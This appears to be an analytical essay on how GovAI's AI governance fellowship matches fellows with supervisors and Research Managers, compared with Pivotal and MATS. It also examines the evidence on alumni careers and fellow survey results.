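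GovAI also began to look beyond its own staff for supervisors, and since summer 2025 it has promised fellows a supervisor from its team or its network. It needed outside supervisors because its research team was small relative to the number of fellows. GovAI expects to host 60 to 70 fellows at once in early 2027, counting both London and Washington. Its research team had 17 people at the end of 2025, and it planned to expand the team by 25–50% in 2026. Even with 50% growth, more than half the fellows would have no supervisor if each researcher took one.

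### How GovAI makes the match

Research Managers do the matching between admission and the first day, which gives them about three months for the winter 2027 cohort. GovAI lists the steps among their duties:

1. They ask GovAI's staff and network to suggest projects.
2. They recruit supervisors.
3. They pair the supervisors with the incoming fellows.

GovAI does not explain in its job advertisements how managers judge a good match, whether fellows can request a particular supervisor, or whether it pays outside supervisors. Fellows don't settle on a topic until about two weeks after they arrive, so managers have to choose a supervisor based on the fellow and a general area. A fellow who plans to study export controls but ends up writing about AI in hospitals may have the wrong supervisor.

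The Washington advertisement refers to "internal and external supervisors", but GovAI does not say what shares come from universities, AI companies and think tanks. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, is probably one of the supervisors from universities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, reports that one of its 2024 fellows was joining GovAI to work on international policy and standards under Trager's supervision. IAPS does not specify whether this was a Seasonal Fellowship or a longer post.

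A breakdown would be useful because supervisors can have conflicts of interest. An employee of an AI company may know better than anyone else how the company tests its models, which would make them an excellent supervisor for a project on testing but an awkward choice for one on whether the law should require those tests.

### Programmes that start with the mentor

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week AI safety fellowship in London, used to select fellows first and find them mentors later, but it reversed the order in 2025. Pivotal's *Applications Open* asks applicants to apply to one or more named mentors, and argues that projects are better defined from the start if an experienced researcher has already thought about which questions are worth answering. Applicants without a preference could still ask Pivotal to match them.

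By 2026, mentors' projects had become part of the selection process. Applicants to Pivotal fill out a general form, which takes most people under an hour, and spend another 15 to 30 minutes on each mentor's part of the application. Shortlisted applicants then do a work task specific to that mentor. Pivotal says a strong match with a mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background.

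MATS combines the two approaches. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, people first apply to broad tracks such as policy and governance, and those who advance then choose among projects led by particular mentors. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, covers 108 people who accepted places. Of these, 37% joined their first-choice project and 61% joined one of their top three. Another 17% joined a project they had not listed, often because they had not submitted a list.

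Starting with the mentor saves time, which matters in a nine-week programme. The mentor has picked the fellow, has a reason to want the project finished, and can start work on the first day. But mentors tend to pick people who already know their subject, and the projects are limited to what interests the mentors. Applicants also have to judge mentors before knowing the field, which is hard for a trade lawyer who has never read a paper on AI.

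GovAI's order gives fellows more freedom. Calvin Duff, who speaks Cantonese, spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including a post in Hong Kong. As a Winter Fellow, Duff studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Few mentors would have thought to advertise that project, which few applicants could have done.

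I think selecting fellows before matching them with supervisors suits GovAI, since it wants experienced people from other fields who bring their own questions. It would also be hard to ask outside supervisors to review so many applications. But this order makes the Research Managers' matching much more important, because a GovAI supervisor may not already know the fellow, whereas a Pivotal mentor has at least seen the fellow's work on a relevant task.

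### The twelve weeks

Fellows spend the first two weeks reading, talking to GovAI's researchers and choosing a project with advice from their supervisor and their Research Manager. For the winter 2027 cohort, this period lasts until the end of January. Fellows carry out the project over the following ten weeks.

The Research Track call for winter 2027 lists reports, white papers, journal articles, op-eds and blog posts as possible outputs. A fellow can finish a good policy report in ten weeks, but a journal article usually needs months of peer review after the fellow has left. Pivotal deals with this by offering strong projects up to six months of further funding, mentoring and office space. About 90% of extensions in its most recent cohort were approved.

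Some fellows finish substantial research. While a Winter Fellow in 2024, Jamie Bernardi co-authored a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. Bernardi entered the fellowship with experience, having co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its course on AI safety.

Outside their projects, fellows can attend weekly seminars on AI governance, as well as Q&As with experts, skills workshops and social events. They also comment on one another's drafts at work-in-progress meetings. This feedback helps make up for a poor match with a supervisor, because someone in a cohort of 45 may well have worked on the problem a fellow is stuck on.

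Fellows vary in how much help they need. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* reports that some fellows "ventured into entirely new intellectual territory" while others extended earlier work. Someone new to a subject needs a supervisor to point out existing work on it, while an expert may mostly need someone to challenge their arguments.

### Supervisors and Research Managers

Supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work. A Research Manager makes sure fellows set clear goals and timelines, and helps them with both the project and the search for their next job. If a fellow is writing about how governments should audit AI companies, for example, the supervisor might object that the proposed auditors would have no legal right to see the evidence they need. The Research Manager might ask why the fellow hasn't sent anyone a draft by week seven, and whether they have contacted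 the government team they hope to join.

Each research manager meets each of their fellows weekly. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, from early 2026, assigns around 15 fellows to each manager in a London cohort of about 45. In Washington, each manager has about 10. At 45 minutes each, 15 meetings take more than 11 hours a week, and the managers also run workshops and host speakers. These GovAI advertisements don't give a minimum number of meetings with supervisors, whereas Pivotal promises weekly meetings with both the mentor and the manager.

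This division of work makes it easier to recruit supervisors. A busy official or professor can agree to read drafts without having to chase a fellow who is behind or explain how to apply for jobs in Brussels. It also gives fellows someone to talk to if they have a problem with their supervisor.

The supervisor's and Research Manager's jobs still overlap. GovAI expects Research Managers to comment on research plans and drafts, so a fellow could get contradictory advice, especially in the first two weeks. A supervisor may favour the more ambitious question while the manager prefers the one the fellow can answer by April. GovAI asks managers to stay in touch with supervisors, which should catch most of these disagreements.

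Managers may also recommend alumni to outside employers, which gives fellows a reason to hide problems from the person who is supposed to help solve them. Managers could reduce this incentive by telling fellows at the start what they would and would not pass on to employers.

### How Applied Track projects changed

GovAI announced a trial of the Applied Track for summer 2026, in which fellows would choose their own projects. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* accepted almost any idea outside traditional research if applicants could explain how it would prepare them for a non-research career in AI governance. Fellows would get a mentor and the usual two weeks to explore.

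For winter 2027, GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects instead. This change began before the new call. GovAI names four organisations that submitted projects for summer 2026: the UK's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the AI safety organisation Far.AI and Oxford's Martin School AI Governance Initiative. Fellows may still have some choice among the pitches. In its autumn 2026 job advertisement, GovAI still describes fellows on both tracks as working on projects of their choice, each with a supervisor.

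Past projects have included organising a series of events, planning an AI safety organisation's outreach and branding, designing a training programme for policymakers, and building tools to automate an organisation's office work. Most of these need a client, because a communications strategy, unlike a research paper written for the whole field, is useful only if an organisation intends to follow it. Working for a partner also lets fellows show their skills to a possible employer, which is probably more useful to an events manager than a supervisor's comments.

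Partners may propose the work they most want done, even if other work would teach a fellow more. A small charity, for example, might want someone to update its mailing list for three months. GovAI would need to reject such projects, and it does not publish its criteria for accepting proposals.

### Where alumni go

About 60% of alumni have settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship, according to GovAI's annual report for 2025. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or different fields. GovAI counts wider AI safety work as a different field, so some of these alumni are doing work that it would also consider valuable.

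GovAI attributes the figure to "recent data" but does not define a longer-term role or say how many people it counted. That number must be small, because only about 84 people, excluding the 2021 cohort, had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026. The figure therefore cannot include fellows from Washington, where the programme began in October 2025, or from the much larger 2025 London cohorts.

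The best outside evidence is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI. Clay found that 12 of the 118 (10%) had gone on to another fellowship, compared with 20% at ERA and 7% at MATS. Clay thought an overall rate above 10% did not seem very efficient. A commenter replied that some people need three months to change career and others six, which seems right to me. Duff, for instance, went from GovAI to a senior fellowship at IAPS.

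Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes now work in AI safety. This is consistent with GovAI's 60%, because Clay counted work in a broader field and did not require the job to be long-term. The estimate is also rough, because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and the data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

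GovAI says its 2025 fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It says Washington alumni have gone to the Department of Commerce and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But GovAI also admits people who already have influential jobs, including Senate staffers and senior officials, so an alumnus in government may have found a job there through the fellowship or returned to one they already had.

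### What fellows report about the programme

GovAI reports that around 90% of fellows say they are very likely to recommend the fellowship to friends or colleagues, and that around 90% consider it much more valuable to their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done. In its most recent alumni survey, respondents estimated that their time at GovAI had increased their future impact on AI governance by around 40%.

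GovAI does not publish the questions, the number of replies or the response rate, or say whether the answers were anonymous. It used the same three figures in February and September 2026, and in its advertisements for both London and Washington, so they are not separate results for each office and may not include the summer 2026 cohorts.

High ratings are common for programmes like this. Pivotal's fellows give it 8.8 out of 10 for quality, though Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed" and are not the same as research impact. Sixteen people completed GovAI's own Policy Program, a part-time remote course, in 2025, and 90% of those who answered the survey would strongly recommend it. GovAI describes that course as guided self-study, workshops and seminars, and does not mention individual supervisors. If it gets the same rating as three months with a supervisor and a weekly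 coach, the rating is little use for judging the supervision.

The 40% figure is more ambitious and harder to interpret. To answer well, alumni would need to know how much they will achieve over their careers and how much they would have achieved without GovAI, but nobody knows either. GovAI also does not state whether 40% is a mean or a median. If nine people answered 0% and one answered 400%, the mean would be 40%, even though nearly all of them reported that the fellowship made no difference.

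MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of the results warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and recommends treating the answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact. GovAI's survey may well have the same bias, though a high response rate would make it less of a concern.

### Separating mentoring from selection

None of these figures can separate the effect of the mentoring from the effect of choosing good people. GovAI favours applicants who already want a career in AI governance, so many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. GovAI reports that 60% of fellows had a job in the field a year later. If 50% would have had one without the fellowship, GovAI raised the share by 10 percentage points, but if only 20% would have, it raised it by 40.

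Even if the programme has a large effect, supervision might account for little of it. When MATS asked its alumni how its programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from MATS's own team, the closest equivalent to a GovAI Research Manager. GovAI's fellows also leave with a well-known name on their CV and a few dozen new contacts, which they would have even if their supervisor gave them no feedback.

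GovAI's new database of alumni careers could show whether alumni working in AI governance after one year are still there after three or five, and whether fellows from the larger cohorts do as well as those from the smaller ones. If GovAI also recorded who supervised each fellow, it could compare fellows who had internal supervisors with those who had external ones, or fellows whose manager had 10 fellows with those whose manager had 15.

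GovAI's pairing method would make such comparisons somewhat fairer. At Pivotal, the most sought-after mentors can choose the strongest applicants, so their fellows would probably do better even if the mentoring were no good. GovAI staff assign supervisors after admission. They may still give the most promising fellows to the best-known supervisors, but GovAI could check for this by comparing fellows' selection scores. It could also assign fellows to managers at random, which would require no extra resources and would show within a few years whether some managers get better results than others.
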